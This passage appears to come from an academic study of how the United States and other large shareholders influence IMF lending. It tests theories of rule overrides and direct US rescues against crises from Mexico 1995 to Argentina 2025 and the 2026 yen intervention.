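Indonesia was one of the world's most populous countries, and a collapse there threatened the whole region. As the crisis reached it in October 1997, the IMF department that reviews loan programs proposed establishing the facts before designing a program for Indonesia. The IMF's representative in Jakarta also advised strongly against rushing. The IMF still moved quickly, although Indonesia had enough reserves to last several months.

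According to the IMF annex on Indonesia, the Fund's management often worked directly with the negotiators in the field, and some senior reviewers felt excluded. The Executive Board followed the talks through frequent informal sessions, and the directors for the G7 countries also met separately. Nobody kept minutes of either set of meetings, so the evaluators had to rely on participants' memories. No director voiced disagreement with the strategy at the board's formal meetings.

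By January 1998 the first program had failed. President Suharto's family and friends controlled banks and monopolies, and the IMF's large shareholders argued that only a clean break with this system would restore confidence. The new program ended a state monopoly on sugar imports, abolished a board that controlled the clove trade, and cut off special support for a national car and an airplane project. It contained no comprehensive plan for the collapsing banks, which the evaluators thought mattered more. They concluded that detailed involvement by the IMF's board, or by a group of major shareholders, had probably added to the pressure for such a long list of reforms.

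The shareholders had gotten their conditions into the program, but they could not get Suharto to accept the reforms. Although he signed the agreement in public, investors doubted that he would carry it out. Some political observers told the evaluators that he had come to see the program as a tool of foreign powers trying to undermine him. The economy shrank by 13 percent in 1998, and Suharto resigned in May of that year.

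The evaluators referred to "major shareholders" without separating American pressure from that of other governments. But although Suharto had been a Western ally for three decades, these shareholders pushed for more conditions rather than the leniency Stone expects.

### Thailand, where Washington did less

Thailand's currency collapsed in July 1997, before the crisis reached Indonesia or Korea. The United States supported the IMF loan to Thailand but put none of its own money into the rescue package. Japan was the package's largest government lender.

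IMF and Thai officials also seem to have largely controlled the program's terms. The original program required a budget surplus of 1 percent of GDP, which threatened to deepen the recession. According to *Asian Flu*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, a new Thai prime minister, Chuan Leekpai, announced in January 1998 that he would ask for relief. IMF staff went to Bangkok in February and agreed to a deficit of 2 percent instead, and the board approved the change on March 4. In this account, the US Treasury Secretary, Robert Rubin, gave the Thai government a muted public endorsement in September 1997 but took no part in relaxing the target.

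Thailand got easier terms by persuading the IMF staff, and there is no sign that it needed US backing. The official history does not rule out Treasury involvement in the talks, however, because the board met in restricted session and the historian had no minutes to consult.

### Russia, 1992 and 1998

Western governments feared that economic failure in Russia could bring back a dictatorship in a country with a huge nuclear arsenal. The IMF's *Russia*, another chapter of the official history, describes the G7 as having a "controlling role" over the Fund's supposedly independent decisions on Russia.

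The negotiations over Russia's quota show how this could work. When Russia applied to join in 1992, the IMF's formulas suggested a share of 2.5 to 3 percent of all quotas, and most directors wanted the lower end. The Russian negotiator, Konstantin Kagalovsky, refused. He bypassed the directors and appealed to senior finance officials in the G7 capitals, while President Boris Yeltsin appealed to President George H. W. Bush. With White House support, Kagalovsky soon won enough backing for 3 percent. That was still far below the 6 percent that Russia could claim by updating the Soviet Union's proposed quota of 1944. Bush's support helped move Russia's share to the top of the range that the staff had calculated, but not beyond it.

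By the summer of 1998, investors were pulling their money out of Russia. On July 13, at the *Press Briefing on Russia* (1998), Stanley Fischer, the IMF's first deputy managing director, announced an extra $11.2 billion for that year. The board would release the first $5.6 billion only after Russia met certain conditions, and both houses of parliament had to approve the necessary measures.

A week later the board approved the money even though, as the IMF (1998) acknowledged, parliament had not backed all the necessary measures. The Fund cut the first payment to $4.8 billion but did not wait for the missing laws. It had also agreed in advance on what to do if parliament refused, so the approval departed less from the announced terms than it first appears.

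The IMF borrowed about $8.3 billion to pay for most of the loan, using an emergency credit line from a group of mostly rich countries (IMF 1998). The United States therefore depended on other creditors to finance the rescue. Stone reports that senior Treasury officials were closely involved in the negotiations with Russia, but the IMF's announcements do not show who wanted it to lend before parliament had acted.

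The rescue lasted less than a month before Russia let the ruble fall and defaulted on much of its government debt in mid-August. *Russia and the IMF*, a critical account, argues that investors had turned down an offer in July to exchange their risky ruble bonds because they expected another bailout. If so, Russia's importance to the West made the crisis harder to contain, because it gave investors a reason to keep those bonds.

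In September a senior IMF official refused to give in to Russian threats of default, or to let the US Congress impose conditions in return for $18 billion in new contributions (Sanger 1998, *I.M.F. Resists 'Blackmail' by Russia and U.S*). But the Fund still needed the money, and when Congress approved it in October, it attached demands for changes in how the Fund lent.

### Argentina, 2001

Argentina had fixed its peso at one US dollar, and by 2001 it could no longer attract enough dollars to defend that rate and pay its debts. US officials disagreed about whether the IMF should keep lending, and the Treasury was reluctant at first.

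On August 21 the IMF's Managing Director, Horst Köhler, announced a plan to add $8 billion to Argentina's loan, bringing it to about $22 billion. The board approved the plan on September 7, when it was already public and a refusal would probably have set off a panic. At the Treasury's urging, the Fund reserved $3 billion of the new money to support a restructuring of Argentina's debt, although nobody had yet designed one.

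This unusual arrangement appears to have been a compromise between officials who wanted to save Argentina and officials who wanted to stop bailouts. Argentina still missed its budget targets, and on December 5 the IMF announced that it could not complete its review of the program, which blocked the next payment. Before the end of the month, the president had resigned and the government had defaulted.

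The United States did not rescue Argentina again in December, though the country's need was even more urgent than it had been in August. American officials had probably lost confidence that more money would help, and investors had had months to prepare for a default, which made it less likely to spread.

### A rule to limit exceptions

In 2002 the IMF adopted a policy on *exceptional access*, meaning loans above its normal limits. The board wanted to make the Fund less vulnerable to pressure to lend to countries that probably couldn't repay. To qualify, a borrower had to meet four criteria:

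1. It faces exceptional pressure on its balance of payments, and a loan of normal size would not be enough.
2. There is a high probability that its public debt is sustainable.
3. It has good prospects of borrowing from private lenders again while it still owes the Fund money.
4. Its policy program has a reasonably strong chance of success.

The policy also required early consultation with the board and a review of each program after it ended. The policy made an override more visible because officials who wanted a very large loan had to explain in writing why the borrower qualified.

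### Greece, 2010

Greece failed the second criterion. Its government could not pay its debts without help, and many IMF staff doubted it could even with help. Normally, private lenders would have had to accept losses before the Fund lent.

European governments had more at stake than the United States because Greece used the euro and banks in other European countries held its bonds. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Two Key IMF Decisions* found that the European Commission, the European Central Bank and some euro-area governments firmly opposed a debt restructuring. Greece had to forgo one as a condition of European aid. A former senior IMF official told the evaluators that "the train had already left the station" by the time Europe invited the IMF to take part in late March 2010.

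Senior IMF staff were almost evenly split. Some thought Greece could recover without restructuring its debt. Others thought the debt was probably unsustainable and that the Fund could manage the effects of a restructuring. A third group also doubted that the debt was sustainable but considered a restructuring too risky or too slow. The Managing Director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, sided with the Europeans.

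The IMF's top lawyer objected to an exception for Greece because the Fund has to treat its members alike, so the staff rewrote the second criterion for everyone. The Fund could now make an exceptionally large loan despite serious doubts about a country's debt if there was a high risk that the crisis would spread internationally. The change also let skeptical officials support the loan without having to state that Greece's debt was sustainable.

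Directors received no advance notice of the new exemption. In April the staff had told them that Greece appeared to meet all four criteria. The exemption was in two sentences of the long staff report on the loan, and few directors understood what they meant until one of them raised the issue during the meeting. On May 9 the board approved the new rule together with the loan. The IMF would lend €30 billion, more than 32 times Greece's quota, as part of a €110 billion package with the European Union (IMF 2010).

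Members holding a majority of the votes preferred to lend without a restructuring. European Union members held roughly a third of the votes, so they too needed partners. The evaluators also concluded that the rule change was an internal IMF matter and that European governments had not asked for it. Those governments had ruled out a restructuring, and IMF officials then found a way to make the loan fit the rules. This resembles the anticipation that Malis and colleagues describe, except that the officials already knew what the powerful members wanted.

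Many private lenders used the delay to reduce their holdings of Greek debt, which left less privately held debt to restructure in 2012. The IMF later judged in its own review that an early restructuring would have been better for Greece. The Fund used the new exemption again for Ireland and Portugal. In Ireland, IMF staff wanted some of the banks' senior creditors to take losses, but could not get support from what the evaluators called "global policymakers".

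The board repealed the exemption in January 2016. Staff argued that postponing action on a country's debt leaves the source of the panic in place. The US Congress had also demanded the repeal a month earlier, when it approved a long-delayed increase in quotas. The United States used a formal power, its veto over quota changes, to restrict the Fund's freedom to make exceptions.

### Argentina, 2018

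The revised policy still allowed an exceptionally large loan to a country whose debt was sustainable "but not with a high probability", if money from other sources improved the country's position enough. The IMF put Argentina in this category in June 2018, when it approved a $50 billion loan, the largest in its history. It raised the total to about $57 billion that October.

President Mauricio Macri of Argentina was a market-friendly reformer facing an election in 2019, and President Trump publicly endorsed his dealings with the Fund. The Congressional Research Service notes that David Lipton, an American, was the IMF's first deputy managing director at the time. These facts make American influence plausible, but they don't show that the United States got Argentina a larger loan than IMF staff or other shareholders wanted.

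The Fund had paid out about $44 billion by August 2019, when Macri did badly in a primary election and investors fled. It made no further payments under the program. The Fund's own 2021 review found that the program had not achieved its aims and that the government had ruled out an early debt restructuring and capital controls. The Fund had followed its written policy, but the policy's criteria left so much to judgment that they did little to prevent another very large loan to a country whose ability to repay was in doubt.

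The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office has since examined how the policy worked from 2002 to 2023. Its *2025 IEO Annual Report* (2025) calls the policy an improvement on the earlier case-by-case approach but finds gaps in its design and in how the Fund applied it.

### Important countries in urgent need?

The cases fit fairly well with Stone's claim that exceptions go to countries in urgent need. Almost all of these loans went to governments that were losing access to private lenders. Indonesia fits only partly, because it still had months of reserves when the Fund rushed to negotiate.

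The evidence is weaker that exceptions go only to countries important to the United States. Thailand's loan was about five times its quota, well above the normal limit, and so was Indonesia's. If the United States cared much less about Thailand, a very large loan is not by itself a sign of American intervention. Korea's loan, at about 19 times its quota, fits Stone's claim better, although Korea's quota was unusually small for its economy.

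These are also famous crises in sizable economies, so they can't show whether the United States leaves small or unimportant borrowers alone. Testing that would require equally detailed records of routine loans to countries that Washington had little reason to care about. No one ranked these borrowers' importance to the United States before the crises began, so the risk of circular reasoning remains.

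Few of the episodes were clear overrides by the United States alone. The $3 billion reserved for an Argentine debt restructuring comes closest. In Korea the large shareholders first refused to press the banks, then pressed them together, and in Greece the Europeans had settled the main question before the IMF joined. The records better support a broader version of Stone's claim, in which several large shareholders share informal control and usually follow whichever of them has the most at stake.

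## When does a leading state act outside the institution instead?

The United States sometimes lends directly to a government in crisis, either instead of the IMF or alongside it. The Maxwell School's *McDowell book examines global lending and bailout history* (2017), a university article about the political scientist Daniel McDowell, lists reasons to leave the lending to the IMF: it reduces the cost and risk to the United States, the United States can influence the Fund's lending anyway, and American politicians can deflect blame if a rescue is unpopular.

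McDowell (2017), in *Brother, Can You Spare a Billion?*, argues that the United States lends directly when it thinks the IMF would be too slow or too small to protect vital American economic and financial interests. If a foreign default could bring down American banks, for example, Washington may fund a rescue itself rather than wait for one that comes too late. McDowell supports this with case studies and statistics from the 1960s to the 2008 financial crisis.

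The theory predicts that Washington will leave a rescue to the IMF unless American finance has a lot at stake in the country and the Fund can't provide enough money in time. A large direct loan to a country whose default would barely affect American finance would count against the theory.

The Fund's speed may depend on the United States. Mody and Saravia found in *The Response Speed of the International Monetary Fund* that countries with political links to the United States were more likely to get an IMF program, but that they got one faster mainly in major crises. If American influence can speed up the Fund, the United States has less need to act outside it.

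### The Treasury's fund and the Federal Reserve's swap lines

The United States has two main ways to lend dollars directly. The Treasury Secretary controls the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF), which Congress created in 1934 to stabilize the dollar. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can offer swap lines to other central banks.

| | Exchange Stabilization Fund | Federal Reserve swap lines |
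|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Treasury Secretary | The Fed's Open Market Committee, or a small subcommittee acting for it |
| Source of the money | An existing pool of dollars, foreign currencies and SDRs | Dollars that the Fed creates |
| Usual borrowers | Emerging economies short of foreign currency | Central banks of rich countries and a few emerging economies |
| Usual purpose | Helping a government make payments or support its currency | Letting a central bank lend dollars to its own banks |

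The Exchange Stabilization Fund is worth more than $200 billion, but most of it is in Special Drawing Rights. Estimates of its readily available money in autumn 2025 ranged from about $22 billion to $35 billion. The Fed has no such limit, but it is supposed to use its swap lines to protect the American economy, not to reward friendly governments.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker* explains that a swap is a loan in the form of two currency exchanges. If a dollar is worth 1,000 pesos, the borrowing central bank hands over 1 trillion pesos and receives $1 billion, which it can lend to its banks. After 90 days, it returns the $1 billion with about $10 million in interest, at 4 percent a year, and gets its pesos back.

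If the peso falls to 1,250 to the dollar, the borrower still owes $1 billion, but if it can't pay, the lender is left with pesos worth only $800 million. The Treasury therefore used to make many ESF loans as bridges to IMF loans, which gave it an assured source of repayment, according to OMFIF's *Argentina, the US Treasury and the $20bn ‘swap’* (2025), by the former Treasury official Mark Sobel.

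### Mexico, 1995

On the night of December 19, 1994, the IMF learned from a US Treasury official's casual remark that Mexico was about to devalue the peso. Mexican officials had kept the Treasury informed but had not told the IMF. *Tequila Hangover*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, describes what followed.

The devaluation did not stop investors from pulling out. Mexico had almost no foreign currency left, and $40 billion to $50 billion of its foreign debt was coming due. Its government did not want an IMF loan, which would have been embarrassing for a country that had just joined the club of advanced economies. Lawrence Summers, who ran international policy at the US Treasury, thought at first that existing swap lines would be enough.

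By January 6 both governments had turned to the IMF. According to the IMF's official history, no government would lend its own money without the IMF's written assurance that Mexico's policies were sound, and the sum was probably too large for any one lender. The IMF has an interest in describing itself as indispensable, but the American money did depend on Mexico's agreement with the IMF.

On January 12 the Treasury announced a plan to guarantee $40 billion of loans to Mexico, which needed congressional approval. The IMF prepared to add $7.8 billion, three times Mexico's quota. Most of its European directors doubted that the crisis would spread. The German director also objected to lending to one country to protect another, arguing that if Argentina was at risk, the Fund should lend to Argentina.

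Congress turned against the guarantees, and on the evening of January 30 House Speaker Newt Gingrich told the White House they would not pass. Around midnight President Clinton agreed to lend $20 billion from the ESF instead, which needed no vote in Congress. Summers called Stanley Fischer at the IMF an hour later. Before seven in the morning, Managing Director Michel Camdessus had decided to ask the board to raise the IMF loan to $17.8 billion, nearly seven times Mexico's quota and far more than the Fund had ever lent.

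The board approved it on February 1. Camdessus later said that central banks offered another $10 billion in short-term support, and that both this and the American money depended on the IMF program.

European finance officials were angry because they believed Summers had promised in Paris two days earlier to consult them before choosing an alternative to the guarantees. Instead, the United States had already decided, and the IMF loan was more than twice the size of the one the Europeans had been arguing about.

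Mexico partly fits McDowell's theory, because American officials feared what a default might do and the Fund's original loan was much too small. But the United States did not bypass the IMF. It committed its own money first, which left the Fund to choose between filling part of the gap and letting the rescue fail. According to the official history, Camdessus devised the larger loan himself that night, and Summers thought nothing more could be done. The Fund went far beyond its normal lending limit without any recorded American request.

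The 1995 Mexican rescue was unpopular in Congress. Senator Alfonse D'Amato suggested in January that $40 billion would work better than a smaller package, but by March he was calling the bailout one of the president's biggest blunders. Congress then restricted large, long-term loans from the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund. The limits did not lapse until the autumn of 1997, which helps explain why the United States put none of its own money into the Thai rescue that August.

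### The Federal Reserve chooses its partners

In 2007 banks in Europe had trouble borrowing dollars to fund their investments in American mortgages and other assets. The Fed opened swap lines with the European and Swiss central banks that December, and by late 2008 it had lines with fourteen central banks. According to the Brookings Institution, borrowing through them peaked at over $580 billion in December 2008, about a quarter of the Fed's total assets. This was far more than the IMF had on loan at the time, and the Fed set no conditions on the borrowers' economic policies.

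The Fed was protecting the United States as well as its partners. OMFIF's *The indispensable central bank* (2020) notes that when foreigners rush for dollars, swap lines reduce both the strain on American markets and the upward pressure on the dollar.

The Fed gave some countries better access than others. Ten central banks got swap lines that they could draw on without further permission. South Korea, Singapore, Mexico and Brazil needed approval to use theirs, and could draw at most $5 billion at a time. At least seven others asked and got nothing: Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey. *Bankers' Trust*, a study of cooperation among central banks, finds that a country was more likely to get a line if American banks had more money at stake there, as McDowell's theory predicts.

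India got no swap line, although American banks had more at stake there than in several countries that did. New Zealand got one despite having some of the weakest banking ties to the United States. *Bankers' Trust* attributes part of the pattern to personal relationships. Fed chair Ben Bernanke and the heads of other major central banks knew and trusted one another, and they often agreed on a swap by phone before consulting their own institutions.

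Much of the evidence for this comes from interviews with the central bankers, who may overrate the importance of their own friendships. Creditworthiness is another possible explanation. In OMFIF's *US-UAE swap would be political, not financial* (2026), Sobel writes that the emerging economies with Fed lines were the strongest performers and wanted the lines partly as a seal of approval. These explanations are hard to separate because only 21 requests are known, and rich countries tend to have sound finances, large American banks and well-connected central bankers.

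The Fed's choices also affected which countries had to borrow from the IMF. South Korea, which had been through an IMF program in 1997, got a Fed swap line and avoided another program. Iceland, which the Fed turned down, was borrowing from the IMF by November 2008.

In 2013 the Fed made its swap lines with Canada, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and the euro area permanent. When the pandemic caused another rush for dollars in March 2020, the Fed reopened temporary lines with the other nine central banks that had them in 2008. It also created a facility that let many more central banks borrow dollars against US government bonds. The Fed did not need to trust these borrowers as much, because it would hold dollar assets instead of a weak foreign currency. But countries without a large stock of those bonds still had to get dollars elsewhere.

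### Argentina, 2025

On October 9, 2025, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a $20 billion swap line for Argentina, using the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF). President Javier Milei had cut spending and inflation but was struggling to hold up the peso before legislative elections on October 26. Argentina's central bank had recently sold more than $1.1 billion of its foreign currency in three days.

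The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Financial Support to Argentina* (2025) reports that Argentina had drawn $2.5 billion from the swap line by the end of October. Neither government published the terms, including how long the line would last. The Treasury also supplied $872 million through SDR transactions and bought pesos directly in the market. The peso purchases were riskier than a swap because the United States would lose money if the peso fell.

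The IMF had already agreed in April to lend Argentina $20 billion over four years, and Flatley and Gillespie (2025) report that the United States supported that loan too. By August Argentina had missed its target for building up reserves and needed a waiver to get the next payment. Setser (2025), in *Will Trump's $20 Billion Backing Help Milei Change Argentina's Fortunes?*, called the new line the first large American rescue of its kind since Mexico, and noted that the United States doesn't usually reward missed IMF targets with an unconditional credit line.

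The case fits only half of McDowell's theory. The Fund was probably too slow, since the election was 17 days away. It may also have been too small, because Argentina was already its largest borrower and other members had good reason to resist lending more. But it is hard to find the vital American economic interest that the theory requires. Bessent called Argentina systemically important, while Setser and Sobel rejected this. The Congressional Research Service notes that Argentina's earlier crises had not generally spread to the United States or the wider world economy.

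Political motives explain the loan better. Milei was an ally of President Trump, who appeared to make American support conditional on an election victory for Milei's party. Bessent also expressed concern about China-linked ports and military facilities in Argentina. If these counted as vital interests, McDowell's theory would cover the loan, but it would also cover almost any other. The theory is more useful as an explanation of defensive lending, which the Argentine loan mostly was not.

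Stone's theory explains why the United States would want to help a strategically important government that badly needs money, but it predicts that the United States would do so by bending the IMF's rules. Bessent instead used the ESF, which let him act without persuading the Fund's other shareholders or Congress, and without having to publish the terms.

Milei's party did better in the election than some pollsters had expected, and markets recovered. By January 2026 Argentina had repaid the $2.5 billion, and Bessent said that American taxpayers had made tens of millions of dollars. But according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina used multilateral funds to repay US$2.5 billion US swap*, an official at Argentina's central bank said the money came from a multilateral lender. The official would not name the lender but said it wasn't the IMF. If this is right, the United States got its money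 back partly because a multilateral institution replaced it as Argentina's creditor.

### Swap lines as foreign policy in 2026

After Argentina, other governments asked for similar arrangements. In April 2026 Bessent said the United States was considering requests from several Gulf and Asian countries, and in May the United Arab Emirates confirmed that it was in talks. *Dollar swaps were once emergency lifelines for foreign powers* (Bove, 2026) reported in mid-June that the talks had not yet produced a deal.

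The UAE has large reserves and did not need the dollars. Its trade minister called a swap line "an elite matter" and said it was not about a bailout. UAE officials hoped for a Fed line like those of the five permanent partners. Sobel thought the UAE wanted a public signal of American support while it was facing Iranian attacks. He thought the Fed should not have considered a line for this purpose, and that even a line from the ESF would have broken with that fund's mostly economic history.

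The Wall Street Journal's *This Economic Weapon Is Worth Congress's Attention* (2026) argued that swap lines cost almost nothing and earn interest, and urged Congress to loosen the rules on them. The Maxwell School's *McDowell Warns of Risks in Using Swap Lines as Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports McDowell's concern that countries could lose confidence in the dollar if they came to think that help depended on their relations with the White House. Sobel pointed out that once the Treasury gives a line to a country that doesn't need one, weaker countries will ask too, and a refusal will look like a judgment on their friendship or their finances.

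On July 31 the Treasury went further and bought yen. The yen had fallen to its lowest level against the dollar in four decades, and the two governments had not bought yen together since 1998. *Washington Assumes the Burden of a Sliding Yen* (Manur, 2026) reports that a photograph taken that day showed a notepad in front of Bessent with a reminder to buy $5 billion to $10 billion of yen. The New York Fed made the purchase for the Treasury, paying in euros from American reserves. Japan spent over $50 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The dollar fell from nearly 164 yen to about 157, but rose back to around 159 by mid-August.

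The United States was helping an ally, but it also had a financial interest in doing so. Japan is the largest foreign owner of US government bonds, with more than $1.1 trillion. Patterson argues in *The Dollar Boomerang Threat* that Washington wanted to keep Japan from selling some of these bonds, because selling them would have raised American interest rates shortly before the midterm elections. Setser (2026) adds in *Why the U.S. Intervened to Prop Up Japan’s Yen* that a weak yen lowers the value of other Asian currencies, which makes it harder for American manufacturers to compete.

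McDowell's defensive motive therefore fits Japan much better than Argentina. But the purchase is a poor example of bypassing the IMF, because Japan did not need a loan and the Fund does not buy currencies to support them.

Two days later Bessent called on the Fed to raise the $60 billion limit on what each foreign central bank could borrow through the facility created in 2020. A higher limit would let Japan get more dollars to buy yen without selling its American bonds. Money, Banking and Financial Markets' *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (2026) objected that this would give a foreign government short-term control over the size of the Fed's balance sheet. The decision belonged to a subcommittee of three Fed officials, whom the Treasury Secretary could press but not overrule.

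The dispute had a precedent in the Mexican rescue. At the Fed's meeting on January 31 and February 1, 1995, Alfred Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, accepted that the Fed's part in the package was legal but called it "a raid on our independence".

### Closing other countries' exits

The United States has also tried to keep other countries from building alternatives to the IMF. In September 1997, during the Asian financial crisis, Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund of about $100 billion. Asian governments would have run the fund without the United States, and it could have lent within the region faster than the IMF, probably with fewer conditions.

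The US Treasury and the IMF's management opposed the plan. They argued that it would duplicate the Fund's work and that governments that could borrow on easier terms would put off painful reforms. The plan would also have weakened American influence, a concern that is hard to separate from the objection about reforms, since Washington favored those reforms. In November, Asian and American officials meeting in Manila agreed on a framework that kept the IMF at the center of any rescue.

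The plan failed partly because the United States opposed it, but China also did not support it, and Asian governments had their own reasons to be wary of a fund led by Japan. The case shows that the United States resisted a rival lender, but not that it could have stopped one that the whole region supported.

A member with a better alternative to the institution will tolerate fewer overrides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that IMF membership is worth 10 a year to an Asian government and each override reduces that value by 2. If the government's best alternative is worth 3, it will tolerate up to three overrides a year, which leave it with 4. If a regional fund raises the alternative to 7, it will tolerate only one, which leaves it with 8. By blocking the regional fund, the leading state can still override the rules three times a year rather than once, without offering members anything new.

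In 2000 China, Japan, South Korea and the countries of Southeast Asia agreed at Chiang Mai to build a network of swap lines. At first a country could borrow only 10 percent of its allowance without an IMF program, and the share has since risen to 40 percent. The lending countries themselves wanted this link, so that someone else would impose conditions on their neighbors. It also meant that a country trying to avoid the IMF could borrow only part of its allowance from the region.

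Argentina had a different alternative, an $18 billion swap line with China, and had used $5 billion of it, largely to repay the IMF.

### Does lending directly replace influence inside the Fund?

In 2008 the Fed's swap lines largely replaced the IMF for the countries that got them. In Mexico, direct American lending led to a larger exception inside the Fund. In Argentina the two loans ran side by side, and the American one may have weakened the Fund's position, because a government that can borrow $20 billion elsewhere has less reason to worry about missing an IMF target.

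In Stone's theory, the threat that the United States will act alone also makes other members more willing to accept overrides, but these episodes offer little direct evidence of this. The European directors had reason to fear a Mexican default in 1995, but nothing suggests they feared the United States would leave them out.

The threat is also weaker than the size of the American economy suggests. The ESF's ready money would not have covered the $57 billion that the IMF promised Argentina in 2018. The Treasury could try to raise more by borrowing from the Fed against the ESF's SDRs, which Setser describes as legal but new. The Fed could lend far more, but its officials would have to agree that the crisis endangered the American economy. The American threat to act alone is therefore most credible in small rescues, where the ESF is enough, and in global panics, where the Fed has its own reasons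 to act. It is less credible when one large country needs a long loan.

Even in small rescues, the US Treasury's loans are safer when the IMF is involved. An IMF program gives the borrower dollars to repay the United States, and the IMF, as an outside body, insists on policies that make repayment likely. If the United States damaged the IMF by bypassing it too often, its own loans would become riskier.

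## What limits how often a leading state can override the rules?

In Stone's theory, an organization lasts only if both the leading state and the other members prefer staying to leaving. These two participation constraints conflict, because anything that makes overrides harder protects the other members but makes the organization less useful to the leading state.

### A worked example

This is an original illustration with invented numbers, not part of Stone's model. In an ordinary period, the other members gain 10 from the organization. In a period when the leading state overrides the rules, they lose 30. Outside the organization they could get 2. If overrides happen in a fraction *p* of periods, membership gives them an average of

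10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 10 − 40*p*.

This is at least 2 only if *p* is 0.2 or less, so they stay only if the leading state overrides the rules in at most 20 percent of periods.

The leading state's stake in getting its way varies from period to period and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. An override harms the state by *c* through lost trust and bad publicity, so the state overrides the rules whenever its stake is above *c*. To keep overrides to 20 percent of periods, *c* has to be at least 80.

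The leading state also gets 5 per period from ordinary cooperation. It overrides the rules in a fraction (100 − *c*)/100 of periods and gains (100 − *c*)/2 on average each time, after paying the cost. Membership is therefore worth

5 + (100 − *c*)²/200,

which is 7 when *c* is 80. If the leading state could get 6 outside, it would accept any cost up to about 86, and the organization would survive with a cost between 80 and 86.

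Now suppose the leading state's outside option rises to 10. It will stay only if *c* falls to about 68, which means it overrides the rules in about 32 percent of periods. The other members would then lose an average of 2.6 per period, so they would leave. They would stay only if their gain in an ordinary period rose from 10 to about 16.8.

| Situation | Lowest cost the other members accept | Highest cost the leading state accepts | Can both stay? |
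|---|---|---|---|
| The leading state could get 6 outside | 80 | About 86 | Yes |
| The leading state could get 10 outside | 80 | About 68 | No |
| The same, but the others gain 16.8 in ordinary periods | About 68 | About 68 | Only just |
| The leading state and the others could each get 6 outside | 90 | About 86 | No |

The harm done by each override matters as much as the number of overrides. If each one did 10 units of harm to the other members instead of 30, they would tolerate overrides in 40 percent of periods. Many overrides at the IMF may be this mild, since an overly generous loan to an American ally does little direct harm to most of the other 189 members.

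The members could also keep the leading state from leaving by giving it a better deal on everyday policy. Suppose its outside option is 10, and the others make concessions that lower their own payoff by 5 per period and raise the leading state's by 5. They also raise the cost of an override to 95, so overrides happen in only 5 percent of periods. The leading state then gets slightly more than 10 and the others get 3, so everyone stays. The trade works because the cost of overriding uses up most of what the leading state gains from it. In practice, though, the leading state might accept the concessions and then threaten to leave again.

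### Borrowers and contributors

The other members have different reasons to stay. Malis and colleagues distinguish countries that borrow from a development bank, such as Argentina, from countries that help pay for it and expect little private benefit, such as Germany. Borrowers have an obvious reason to belong. Contributors could fund development projects themselves, so the bank has to offer them something more. In this account, it offers them a share in a fund to which the leading state contributes heavily, and a staff that is good at finding worthwhile projects.

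Overrides hurt contributors when their money goes to worse projects for political reasons, and borrowers when they get harsher terms than an American ally with the same problem. But a borrower in a crisis has almost no alternative and will put up with a great deal. It can respond more easily after it recovers, by trying to make sure it never needs the IMF again.

### What Asian governments did after 1997

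After the crisis of 1997, several Asian governments built up large reserves of foreign currency, which a central bank can spend in a panic instead of asking the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for a loan. South Korea's reserves were many times larger a decade after its crisis. Governments in the region also set up the Chiang Mai network of swap lines, but its link to IMF programs made it only a partial alternative to the Fund. China has since created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which gives borrowers another source of money for development.

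These countries all stayed in the IMF, but neither the Fund nor a state working through it has much influence over a government that doesn't need to borrow.

Countries also had reasons to save other than distrust of the IMF. A government that buys dollars to keep its currency cheap for exporters accumulates reserves in the process, and a country that has been through a financial panic might want more savings even if it trusted the Fund. Comparing countries that can expect favors with countries that can't is more informative. Malis and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lipscy and Lee as evidence that allies of the United States and other powerful states hold lower reserves and have more currency and banking crises. This fits the idea that countries without a powerful ally save more to protect themselves. However, allies might also save less because they expect direct help from Washington, like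 the loan Mexico got in 1995.

The savings that reduced American influence over Asian borrowers also lowered US borrowing costs, because central banks keep much of their reserves in US government bonds. This partly offsets the loss of influence.

### Members rarely leave

Governments seldom leave an international organization they dislike. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across more than 500 organizations. About half of the states that left eventually rejoined.

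This might mean that leading states keep their overrides within limits others will accept, or that the others have no better alternative. One of the largest waves of withdrawals came between 1949 and 1952, when the Soviet Union and other Eastern European countries left bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and formed their own regional organizations. The Cold War would have divided these governments from the West anyway, but they also had an alternative that most dissatisfied members lack.

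Leaving also damages a state's reputation. *Exit from International Organizations*, a book by the same researchers, finds that after a country withdraws, investors see it as riskier, other states become less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Its material losses are limited on average, partly because states choose to leave when they have little to lose. The damage to reputation makes leaving less attractive to a member that depends on foreign investors, so a leading state can override the rules more often before that member leaves.

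### Loans the United States could not stop

The United States regularly fails to stop loans it opposes at the development banks. In the late 1970s, US law required it to oppose loans to governments that consistently committed gross human rights violations, unless the money served people's basic needs. The National Security Council's *Response to PD-30* (1978), a confidential government review, covered more than 500 loans since January 1977. The United States had voted against 10 of them and abstained on 17 because of human rights, but the banks approved all 27. By 1981, the United States had voted against or abstained on 122 loans to 16 countries on these grounds, according to Multinational Monitor (1981).

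A later law, the Pelosi Amendment, barred American directors from supporting a project likely to harm the environment unless an environmental assessment had been public for 120 days. In *Multilateral Development Banks' Environmental Assessment and Information Policies* (1998), Sanford and Fletcher counted more than 100 American votes in opposition between 1992 and 1996, most abstentions. The banks approved nearly all of these loans too.

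In August 2025 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that finances private companies, approved up to $250 million for a factory in Oman that would make material for solar panels, over the American director's objection. The directors representing Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries abstained, according to *World Bank's IFC approves Oman polysilicon project loan over US objection*, a Reuters report in The New Arab. One source said that these countries and the United States saw the factory as effectively a Chinese enterprise that would add to a global glut. The US Treasury responded that it would keep using its "voice and vote" in such institutions, according to pv magazine's *IFC loans $250 million for Oman polysilicon project* (2025).

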